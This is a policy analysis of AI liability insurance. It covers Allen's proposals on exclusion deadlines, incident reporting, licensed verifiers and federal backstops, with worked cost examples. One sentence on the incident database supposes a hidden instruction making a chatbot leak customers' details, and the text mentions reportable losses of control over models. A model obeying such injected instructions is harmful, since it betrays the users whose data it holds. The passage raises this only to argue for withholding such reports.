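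The map would be useful too, but Allen's version would show only which exclusions insurers may use. He calls it cheap because it would compile filings that states have already approved. Trades Coverage and Insuraviews already compile filings, and the NAIC itself runs SERFF. Congress and the states need to know which exclusions insurers have added, in how many policies and for what kinds of business. They would also need this information from surplus lines insurers.

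### What happened when Lloyd's required an answer

The deadline for insurers to declare a position is the riskiest part of Allen's proposal. He bases it on a Lloyd's of London rule. In July 2019, Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other types in stages, the last beginning in July 2021.

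The rule made policies clearer, as intended. But Lloyd's let insurers choose whether to cover or exclude cyber losses, and many chose to exclude them. The Lloyd's Market Association published two model clauses for property policies in late 2019. One excluded all cyber losses, and the other excluded most but kept cover for a fire or explosion caused by an accidental computer failure. According to Lyons, the industry's effort to end silent cyber produced "a multitude of cyber exclusions" and a booming market for separate cyber insurance.

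Allen accepts that a deadline for AI would produce some new exclusions, but argues that businesses would at least see the gaps, and that "visible gaps generally get priced and filled." Insurers did fill the gaps for data breaches and ransomware, but have done so less reliably for physical damage. Many cyber policies don't pay for damaged buildings or machinery, while property policies may now exclude damage caused by hackers. A factory owner could have both policies and still lack cover when an attack wrecks a furnace. Specialist insurance covers this, but the owner has to know to ask for it.

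The hardware shop could easily face a similar gap if its general liability insurer excluded injuries caused by a chatbot, because its cyber policy would seldom cover them.

The timing is also less favourable than it was for cyber. By 2019, businesses had been able to buy separate cyber insurance for two decades. AI insurance is much newer. Hinton reports that no insurer had filed a separate AI policy in the admitted market when RAND wrote its study. Even in that established market for cyber insurance, customers faced steep price rises in 2021, just as Lloyd's was finishing its changes.

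Suppose the shop's silent policy has an 80 percent chance of paying the $400,000 claim. If the claim arises, the policy is worth $320,000 on average. Now suppose that after a deadline, half of insurers expressly cover chatbot injuries and half exclude them. A shop chosen at random would then have $200,000 of protection on average.

On these figures, the deadline leaves shops with less cover unless more than 80 percent of insurers choose to include AI. The calculation leaves out the value of knowing what a policy covers. A shop that knows about an exclusion can remove its chatbot, change insurers or buy separate cover, and it avoids years of litigation over what its policy means. But these advantages are much smaller if no affordable replacement exists.

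RAND's findings make this a serious concern. If silent insurers are the largest group, a deadline would force most of the market to choose between covering and excluding AI losses while insurers have little data and exclusion is the safer choice. Although Allen's plan is meant to stop insurers from withdrawing cover, the deadline could speed up the withdrawal and remove more cover than the exclusions filed so far have.

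The AIUC coalition has recommended a similar declaration rule. Some of its members have good reasons to want clearer policies, but AIUC would also gain customers if ordinary insurers responded to the rule by excluding AI.

Regulators could reduce the danger by agreeing on the limits of exclusions before setting the deadline. They could also start with cyber insurance, where several companies already offer express AI cover, and leave general liability until shops can buy replacement cover. Lloyd's also introduced its rule in stages, though it started with property. Alternatively, regulators could let insurers choose among full cover, a stated sublimit and a narrow exclusion, but ban blanket exclusions. A shop with a $250,000 sublimit would at least know how much cover it had.

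Enforcement would be harder in the United States than at Lloyd's. Lloyd's decides which insurers may trade in its market and reviews their business plans, so it could make them comply. The NAIC can coordinate commissioners and write model rules, but each state decides whether to adopt them. Allen is right that commissioners could form a working group without new legislation, but some states might need new rules or laws to enforce a binding national deadline.

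### What regulators have done since September

The NAIC has shown no public sign of creating Allen's working group since his paper appeared in September 2026. Its work on AI has mostly concerned insurers' own use of it, for example to set prices or decide claims. The model bulletin it adopted in December 2023 addresses this use, not the AI cover that insurers sell to other businesses.

The NAIC's more recent work follows the same pattern. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports from the NAIC's August meeting that regulators were making AI governance part of their examinations of insurers. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes a wider trial of methods for evaluating insurers' AI. These projects are sensible, but an insurer could pass every examination and still exclude AI losses from all its policies.

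The NAIC may also be wary of federal involvement. In a policy brief, it supports state oversight of insurers' AI and opposes federal laws that would override it. Allen's proposal leaves commissioners in charge, so it needn't conflict with that position, but the federal agencies would probably have to accept an advisory role.

Commissioners could start by measuring how much AI cover insurers have withdrawn, without deciding what insurers ought to cover. Since the mid-2010s, they have made insurers report yearly figures on cyber policies, including premiums and claims. They could ask for similar figures on AI: how many policies of each type have an AI exclusion, how many have a sublimit, how many expressly cover AI, and how many claims insurers have refused because of AI. Insurers issue the endorsements, so they should be able to count them. If commissioners required these figures for 2027,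 the first results would probably arrive in spring 2028.

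## Whether incident reports and licensed verifiers would let insurers price AI

Regulators could count AI exclusions to learn how much cover businesses have lost, but an insurer couldn't use that count to decide what to charge the hardware shop for covering its chatbot. Two of Gregory Allen's recommendations could help insurers set a price: a national database of AI incidents, and licensed independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check AI systems. Insurers would also need to know how many AI systems are in use, and they would need evidence that systems that pass a check cause fewer losses, which nobody has yet produced.

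### Why pilots report their mistakes

The database in the CSIS paper would have two tracks. On the first, companies would voluntarily report incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would remove their names. On the second, the law would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Congress would have to define "severe" and set a reporting deadline.

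Allen models the voluntary track on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, without causing harm, can report the mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way, it generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year.

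Pilots gain a lot from this because the FAA can take away their livelihood. The hardware shop would gain much less by reporting to NIST, which doesn't license chatbots or fine their owners and so has no penalty to waive. The shop would mostly worry that an injured customer's lawyer might get the report. Allen says the voluntary track needs no legislation, but also that only legislation can keep reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Until Congress passes such a law, the shop's lawyer would probably advise it not to report.

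Allen describes "a remarkable consensus" in favour of a database, but supporters want different kinds. The coalition led by AIUC recommends voluntary, anonymous reports. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make reporting compulsory. The Brussels think tank Bruegel proposes a public registry for the European Union. A company that would report a near miss in confidence might well refuse to do so in public.

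He also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities, since attackers learn nothing useful from a report that an AI system invented a medical code. A report of the chatbot's advice about bleach wouldn't help them either. But if a hidden instruction made the chatbot reveal customers' details, criminals could try the same instruction on other chatbots. NIST would need to hold back reports like that until vendors had fixed the problem.

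### From 50 reports to a price

Allen expects the voluntary track to give insurers the data they lack on how often losses occur. Yet NASA warns against using its aviation reports to judge how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Researchers instead calculate accident rates from airlines' mandatory reports, which cover every accident, and the government's count of flights.

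AI insurers would need similar records. Suppose NIST receives 50 reports in a year of shop chatbots whose advice injured a customer, and the injuries cost an average of $200,000. The basic calculation is:

expected yearly cost per chatbot = (number of incidents ÷ number of chatbots in use) × average cost

| Chatbots in use | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected yearly cost per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
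| 1,000 | 5 percent | $10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 percent | $500 |
| 500,000 | 0.01 percent | $20 |

An insurer could cover a $20 risk without charging for it, but a $10,000 premium would persuade most shops to switch the chatbot off. The same 50 reports are consistent with either figure, so a wrong guess about the number of chatbots could make the insurer's estimate wrong by a factor of 500. Chance matters much less. A year with 50 incidents is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 37 to 66, so bad luck might make the estimate wrong by about a third.

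Shops also won't report every injury. If they report one in ten, the actual number is 500, and the costs in the table could be up to ten times as high. The increase would be smaller if unreported injuries were mostly minor.

The average cost can mislead an insurer too. Suppose 49 of the injuries cost $4,000 each and one cost $9.8 million. The average is still about $200,000, but if every shop had a $1 million policy limit, insurers would pay about $1.2 million in total. If each of the 50 injuries cost $200,000, they would pay $10 million. So the database would have to record the size of each loss.

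NIST would also have to record who paid. The shop's insurer might owe nothing if a court held the chatbot's vendor responsible, or it might spend $100,000 on lawyers in a case the shop won. Nobody knows the outcome a week after an incident, and a lawsuit can take years, so NIST would have to ask the company again later. It couldn't do that if it had deleted the company's name. NIST could keep the names in a separate, confidential file, but companies would have to trust NIST to protect it.

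Insurers' own records may be a better source than a national database. An insurer knows how many customers it covers, what it paid them and why. Many insurers already send data on premiums and claims to ISO, which pools the figures to help them set prices. If they also marked which customers had a public chatbot and which claims involved AI, ISO could calculate a rate. But insurers that exclude AI pay no AI claims, so their records would not show what AI losses cost. A national database would still be useful for uninsured losses and near misses.

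Trout thinks the worry about missing loss data is misleading, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and insurers already know what many lawsuits cost. His example is nuclear insurers in the 1970s, who had very little data but estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one for every 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers can price a new risk before many losses occur. But nuclear insurers knew exactly how many reactors were running, and reactors change slowly. Trout thinks the speed of change is the real difficulty in pricing AI, and he still calls shared incident data critical.

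Some states have begun to require incident reports from developers of the most advanced AI models. California's rule took effect in January 2026 and generally gives developers 15 days to report. New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours when their laws take effect in January 2027. The laws cover events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The hardware shop doesn't develop models, and its chatbot's advice about bleach probably wouldn't qualify, so its insurer will learn very little from the reports.

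### How a licensed verifier would work

Suppose the chatbot's vendor wants to show that the chatbot won't give dangerous safety advice. It would apply to a verifier licensed by the state to check for that risk. To get its licence, the verifier would have told the state what level of risk it considers acceptable, how it measures that risk and how it monitors a system afterwards. The verifier would test the chatbot, examine the vendor's procedures and perhaps demand changes before passing the chatbot. An insurer could then charge the vendor a lower premium or restore its AI cover.

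Verifiers need standards to check against. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* suggests existing frameworks, including one from NIST and the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models. These frameworks describe sensible practices but don't specify how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice and still pass. Allen wants NIST to bring together the groups now writing AI standards and publish a common reference for verifiers, insurers and states.

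A verifier that asks 3,000 safety questions and gets no dangerous answers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such answers is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. A chatbot that answers 10,000 safety questions a year could therefore pass this strict test and still give up to about ten dangerous answers. Automated testing could raise the number of questions to three million, but the result would be useful only if the questions resembled those customers ask.

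### Two laws and two proposals

| | Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Ohio House Bill 628 | California Senate Bill 813 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| What they check | AI models, for risks each verifier names | AI models and applications, for risks named in the licence | Risks of AI systems and models | Large developers' safety frameworks and controls |
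| Is a check compulsory? | No | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Who pays the verifier | Not specified | Not specified | The company may pay, but not according to the result | The developer hires it |
| Legal effect of a pass | A company can use it as evidence in private injury and property suits | Courts presume the defendant isn't liable | Relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive | Evidence that the developer is complying with the act |
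| Progress | Law, with a pilot from 1 October 2027 | Still in committee in August 2026 | Law, with rules due by 1 January 2028 | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |

In December 2026, then, insurers can't yet rely on a pass from a verifier licensed under any of these measures.

Allen overstates what two of them do. He says Connecticut gives a pass "defined evidentiary weight", but the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) doesn't specify how much a pass should count. The act lets a company show its pass to the court when somebody sues over an injury or damaged property. The company can't use the pass against the state's attorney general, and can't use it at all if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. The start date is 1 October 2027, not 1 July as Allen says.

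The safe harbour from liability that he describes for certified systems was in earlier versions of the Californian bill, but it is not in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The March 2025 version would have given these systems immunity from civil suits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care.

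Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that it sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether companies' AI controls comply with California law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing.

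Ohio's proposal has the strongest legal effect. Suppose a verifier had checked the shop's chatbot for dangerous safety advice and passed it, and the customer who breathed chlorine gas sued. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the court would presume that the defendant wasn't liable. The customer would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or failing to report a new risk. That is a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require, and ordinary carelessness by the vendor wouldn't normally be enough. The customer would also have to prove that the misconduct caused the injury. The bill doesn't limit the presumption to vendors, so it could protect the shop as well.

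The Ohio presumption would make chatbots cheaper to insure whether or not it made them safer, because fewer injured customers would win their cases. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends on 31 December. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored Allen's research, testified for the bill in March at one of the last hearings listed in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

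The federal draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire a licensed verifier within a year and repeat the check every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the two representatives then turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

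The FRONTIER Act moves licensing to a new under secretary of commerce, who would also receive incident reports. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and separate auditors would check that developers follow their own frameworks. This work could be valuable to an insurer covering a developer, but the hardware shop's insurer would learn almost nothing from it about how a particular chatbot answers questions about bleach.

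### A private standard tied to insurance

An AI agent must pass an audit before AIUC insures it. The audit uses AIUC-1, a private standard that covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside evaluators test certified agents every quarter, according to CSIS. The insurance gives a vendor such as ElevenLabs, which became a named policyholder in February 2026, a reason to pay for the audit even if no law requires it or gives it legal effect.

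AIUC benefits when agents pass its standard, AIUC-1, because it can't insure the ones that fail. It would also suffer if certified agents caused heavy losses, because the insurers that fund most of its claims could stop backing it. But those insurers might need several years of claims to find out that the standard was too lenient. Without published claims figures, outsiders can't yet tell whether AIUC-1 predicts losses.

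### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones. He compares them with the banks that issued mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so a strict agency could lose work to a competitor.

Shopping around can work even if every verifier is honest. Suppose Connecticut approves five verifiers, and each has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous chatbot. If the vendor can try all five and show people only the passes, the chance of getting at least one is:

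1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

The figure would be lower if the verifiers tended to miss the same faults, and higher if they relaxed their tests to win customers. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods, but more verifiers also give a vendor more chances to find a lenient one.

Allen replies that the rating agencies were "supervised by no one", whereas verifiers would need a public licence. His claim about the agencies is wrong for the end of the mortgage boom. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to register, inspect and penalise them, and its main rules took effect in June 2007. The claim is closer to the truth for earlier years, when the SEC recognised certain agencies but barely supervised them. By mid-2007 the agencies had already rated most of the bonds that later failed,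 so the crisis wasn't a fair test of the new law.

The 2006 law, however, barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An AI regulator with the same limit could punish a verifier for hiding a conflict of interest but couldn't make it replace a weak test. Ohio's bill is better in this respect because the attorney general could reject a verifier's methods before licensing it and whenever it changed them.

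Neither Connecticut's measure nor Ohio's bars verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them, though Allen says both do. Ohio's has such a ban, but it applies to members of a state advisory council that would help the attorney general. Ohio's verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and follow conflict-of-interest rules that the attorney general would write later. Connecticut asks verifiers to submit their own policies for avoiding conflicts.

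His better argument is that an insurer that relies on a pass risks its own money, so it would soon stop giving discounts for passes from a lenient verifier. But a vendor may want the pass mainly for its effect in court, and under Ohio's bill, a lenient verifier's pass would create the same presumption as a strict verifier's. Rating agencies had a similar advantage, because financial rules often depended on a bond's rating, which made a good rating valuable even to a bank that doubted it.

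Ohio would try to deter leniency with a severe penalty. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if any system it had passed caused a material harm of the kind the verifier checks for, but could first let the verifier fix the problem. Suppose a verifier passes 1,000 chatbots, each with a 0.1 percent chance of injuring someone in a year. The chance of at least one injury that year is 63 percent. Good verifiers might decide the business isn't worth the risk. Connecticut can also withdraw approval after a harm, but only if the harm reflects a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

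California lets the company being checked pay the verifier at reasonable market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but a verifier may still want the company's repeat business. Verifiers can also depend on developers in other ways. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an OpenAI incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

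A state could reduce shopping for verifiers by assigning them at random and paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into. It could also make verifiers report each failed check to the regulator by name, so that a vendor couldn't fail four checks, pass a fifth and disclose only the pass. Ohio's bill would require a list of the systems that passed, but only combined figures on the results of checks.

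### When the model changes

A verifier's pass may mean little after the developer updates the model. Connecticut's verifiers must have procedures for rechecking a model after a material change, including a change to its training data or intended use, and for suspending its pass if necessary. In Ohio, companies would have to tell the verifier about changes that affect the risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a 180-day deadline for federal rules defining substantial modifications. California's law doesn't require a new check after an update.

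Noticing the change may be harder than checking the system again. The shop's vendor probably builds its chatbot on another company's model. That company might consider an update minor even though it makes the chatbot worse at chemistry, and the vendor can't report an update it doesn't know about.

Regular checks help, but a harmful update can stay in use until the next one. If the update is equally likely to arrive at any time, that would take about six weeks on average with quarterly tests like AIUC's, and about three months with checks every six months, as in the federal draft. A chatbot that answers 10,000 safety questions a year would answer about 1,250 in six weeks.

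An insurer could instead limit its cover to a named version of the model. The vendor would keep using that version until the new one had passed the same tests. Many developers let business customers stay on an older version for a while, but they eventually retire it, and waiting for the tests could delay an urgent security fix.

### Whether verified systems cause fewer losses

Allen suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower prices or restore cover for verified systems, without waiting for new legislation. States generally expect an insurer's prices to reflect its expected costs, so insurers would need evidence that verified systems cost less to insure.

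Car safety provides a good example of such evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared its crash-test ratings with real crashes. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests were 46 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". Researchers can make this comparison because the United States keeps records of fatal crashes, and vehicle registrations show how many cars of each model are in use.

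Comparing verified and unverified chatbots could be misleading, since careful vendors are more likely to apply for verification. If more companies apply than Connecticut's five verifiers can handle, the state could get better evidence by choosing at random which go first and comparing injuries caused by their chatbots with those caused by the chatbots of companies still waiting. If 2 percent of unverified chatbots and 1 percent of verified ones injured somebody each year, researchers would need about 2,300 chatbots in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For rarer injuries, they would need many more chatbots, or they could count dangerous answers in a sample of conversations.

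Comparisons of verified and unverified chatbots should count injuries as well as insurance claims. Under a law like Ohio's, people injured by a verified chatbot would find it harder to win in court, so insurers would pay out less on verified chatbots even if they injured as many people as unverified ones. The smaller payouts would justify a lower premium, but they would not be evidence that verification makes chatbots safer.

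Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after the law takes effect. The state must first approve verifiers, who then have to check some systems, so there may be very few injuries to study by then. The law also doesn't require unverified companies to report injuries, which leaves the evaluators without a comparison group. The state could recruit one before the pilot begins by asking a sample of unverified companies to report the same kinds of incidents, along with how many conversations their systems handle.

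## Who should pay for a catastrophic loss across many firms

Verifiers may make AI failures rarer, but someone still has to pay if one model fails at thousands of businesses in the same month. AI developers should pay first, because they control the models and the largest have far more money than insurers will risk on covering them. A government promise to cover losses beyond the developers' means could help, but it would cost more than Gregory Allen suggests, and Congress would struggle to define when it applies.

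### What the developers could pay

OpenAI bought cover of up to $300 million through the broker Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that, at $1.5 billion. CSIS says Anthropic is paying the settlement from its own balance sheet, but Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't fully cover it, so insurers may have paid part.

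Anthropic has since warned investors about the limits of its insurance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Anthropic wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warned that one insurer, or even the entire industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over omissions. Still, Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it, so its warning is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

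Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Developers usually cap their liability to business customers at a year's fees, with copyright as the main exception. If a developer had given 10,000 customers an uncapped copyright indemnity, and a court ruling exposed each of them to a $500,000 claim, the developer would owe $5 billion.

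A developer without enough insurance may still have the money to cover a large loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The copyright settlement is about 1 percent of that. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so the $131 billion isn't spare, and a disaster would probably cut its revenue just as the claims arrived. But it could pay several billion dollars without insurance, which many smaller developers could not do.

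### Why a captive adds no outside money

A captive, the kind of in-house insurer that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored, wouldn't by itself increase the amount either company could pay, because the captive's money comes from its parent. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $2 billion lawsuit, the captive pays $500 million and the developer pays the other $1.5 billion. The group loses $2 billion in total, the same as it would have without the captive.

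A captive can still bring tax advantages, and it lets the company buy cover from reinsurers, which mostly deal with other insurers. If the captive kept the first $200 million of a loss and a reinsurer agreed to pay the next $300 million, that $300 million would come from outside the company. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

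None of this helps the hardware shop, because a developer's captive insures the developer. The shop would still depend on its own policy and its contract with the chatbot's vendor.

### Three schemes that governments already run

Private insurers need to have the money for a disaster before it happens, which is why correlated losses were so expensive to insure in the earlier example. The main advantage of involving a government is that it can borrow the money afterwards and spread the cost over many years.

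**Nuclear accidents.** Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't offer enough cover for commercial reactors. The scheme applies when a nuclear incident makes somebody liable for harm to the public. The plant's operator pays first, using the $500 million of private insurance it must buy for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of every American commercial reactor must share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, this levy could raise nearly $15.8 billion, bringing the total to roughly $16.3 billion. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full levy would take about seven years.

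The act caps liability at the total of these two sources of money. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary for full compensation. Congress could spend public money or charge the industry more. Allen's statement that the federal government "stands behind both" sources is therefore too strong for commercial reactors. The original act included a federal guarantee of $500 million, which the levy gradually replaced. No accident has yet been expensive enough to trigger the levy. Three Mile Island, in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The act runs until the end of 2065.

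**Terrorism in the United States.** Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, though they can charge for it. The federal government shares the losses only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays claims up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the scheme. Above that, the Treasury pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent, until total losses reach $100 billion.

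Insurers pay the Treasury nothing in advance. If the Treasury has to pay, it can recover some or all of the money through a surcharge on business insurance policies. No Treasury secretary has ever certified any attack, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

**Terrorism in Britain.** IRA bombs in the City of London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. In 1993 the British government and insurers set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers. It covers an attack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism or, if the Treasury refuses, a tribunal rules that it was. The member insurers pay first, each up to a fixed amount. Pool Re pays next, from roughly £7 billion of its own funds and more than £2 billion of private reinsurance. If that runs out, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this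 guarantee but has never had to use it.

### Allen's two versions of a backstop

Allen's third recommendation is that Congress prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay for AI losses too large for private insurers or an industry pool. In his opening judgements he calls for one modelled on the terrorism act, but in his recommendations he prefers the Price-Anderson model, citing the AIUC coalition's warning that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard.

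In the coalition's own sketch, as CSIS describes it, a company or its insurer would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss (the private retention). An industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay next, and the government would back the pool.

Suppose a fault in a popular model causes $30 billion in losses. Under the nuclear-style scheme in the table, the developer at fault bears the $500 million retention, as a reactor operator would, and the government agrees to pay whatever the pool can't. Under the terrorism-style scheme, insurers together bear $15 billion before the Treasury contributes, plus 20 percent of the remaining $15 billion.

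| Design | Developer at fault | Pool funded by all developers | Ordinary insurers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style, $10 billion pool | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $19.5 billion |
| Nuclear-style, $20 billion pool | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $9.5 billion |
| Nuclear-style, $30 billion pool | $0.5 billion | $29.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Terrorism-style | Nothing | No pool | $18 billion | $12 billion |

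In the first three rows, people pay in the same order, but the government's bill ranges from nothing to $19.5 billion. The precise figures therefore matter, though Allen says they matter less than the order. In the $100 billion event that the coalition describes elsewhere, the government would have to pay $69.5 billion even with a $30 billion pool.

The choice of design matters even more because it determines who pays. Under the terrorism act's current rules, the Treasury would have to recover 140 percent of its $12 billion, or $16.8 billion, through the surcharge on business policies. The hardware shop would pay the surcharge even if it had never used a chatbot, while the scheme would charge the developer nothing. Insurers could sue the developer to recover what they had paid, but its contracts might limit the amount.

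Spreading the cost this way makes sense for terrorism because nobody can collect a levy from terrorists. AI developers are easy to find and some are very rich, so there is less reason to charge every business in the country for their mistakes. Allen was right to prefer the nuclear model in his recommendations.

Allen may, however, be using the coalition's figures for a different kind of disaster. According to GovAI's summary, the coalition's discussion of catastrophic cover concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI. Allen wants a backstop for a model failure that causes ordinary business losses at thousands of companies. A pool designed for one might be the wrong size for the other. Besides government backstops, the coalition also lists catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a mutual insurer owned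 by developers as possibilities.

### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

The main difficulty, which Allen recognizes, is that businesses use AI models in millions of different ways, whereas the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one federal regulator. He raises this objection to Yoshua Bengio's proposal for compulsory insurance, but it applies equally to his own. He accepts that an AI version would need a new trigger and a new way of dividing the cost among developers, vendors and users.

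The lack of a single site is less of a problem for deciding who pays. Under nuclear law, the operator's insurance and the industry levy cover whoever is liable for a reactor accident, including a builder or the supplier of a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out which company's insurer to pursue. Congress could similarly make developers fund a pool that pays for harm from a defective model, whether the injured person sues the developer, the chatbot's vendor or the hardware shop.

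If a shop ignored the developer's warning not to use the model for chemical safety advice, and the pool still paid the entire claim, the shop would have little reason to heed the next warning. A scheme could make each business, or its insurer, bear the first $250,000 of a claim, so that the business's choices still affected what it paid.

Developers also differ much more than reactors do. Charging every reactor the same maximum is reasonably fair, but a flat levy that was trivial for one developer would ruin another. Congress could instead divide the levy in proportion to revenue. If three developers had annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, their shares of a $20 billion levy would be $12 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though, because a model that writes advertisements may earn more than one that controls machinery.

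A levy on so few companies could also fall well short if one of them can't pay. If five equal developers each owe $4 billion and the one at fault goes bankrupt, the AI pool shrinks by 20 percent, whereas the nuclear pool shrinks by only about 1 percent if a company that owns one of the 95 reactors can't pay. The other developers might also struggle to pay, since a disaster could frighten customers away from all of them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear utilities had to contribute to a compensation fund while most of their reactors stood idle.

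Some models have no obvious company to charge. A business can download an open model such as Meta's Llama, alter it and run it on its own computers without paying the developer. If the altered model fails, the developer can reasonably say it had no control over the result. If a foreign developer with no American assets made the model, the government might be unable to collect the levy. Congress could limit the scheme to models whose developers contribute, but then some of the businesses it was meant to protect would have no cover.

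Leung and colleagues suggest asking which obstacle to insurance each scheme would remove, rather than copying a scheme built for another large risk. An industry levy makes more money available for a large loss, but it doesn't make the losses less correlated. A government guarantee provides money even when all the developers are in difficulty at once. Neither scheme helps an insurer estimate how likely the disaster is.

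### Whether an unused backstop would cost nothing

Allen argues that if the optimists are right about AI insurance, a backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing." The Treasury would spend no cash in that case, but taxpayers would still have carried a risk without being paid for it.

Suppose the $30 billion loss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the government has promised to pay $9.5 billion of it. The promise has an expected cost of $95 million a year. There is a 90 percent chance that the government would pay nothing in the first ten years. The scheme would then appear to have been free, though a private insurer would have charged at least $950 million over that period for the same promise.

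The reactor owners' experience suggests this kind of subsidy can be small. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cap on their liability was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, even though the industry levy had never been needed. But engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly as well.

A promise of rescue can also make companies less careful. Suppose a developer could halve the 1 percent risk by spending $60 million a year on a safeguard. The safeguard would prevent $150 million of expected losses a year, so it is worth buying. The table shows who would benefit if five equal developers shared a $20 billion pool.

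| Who saves money | Amount at stake in the disaster | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that buys it | $4.5 billion | $22.5 million |
| The other four developers | $16 billion | $80 million |
| The government | $9.5 billion | $47.5 million |

The developer would spend $60 million to save itself $22.5 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A developer rich enough to pay the full $30 billion would have bought the safeguard if it had faced the loss alone. In this example, the industry pool weakens the developer's motive more than the government's promise does.

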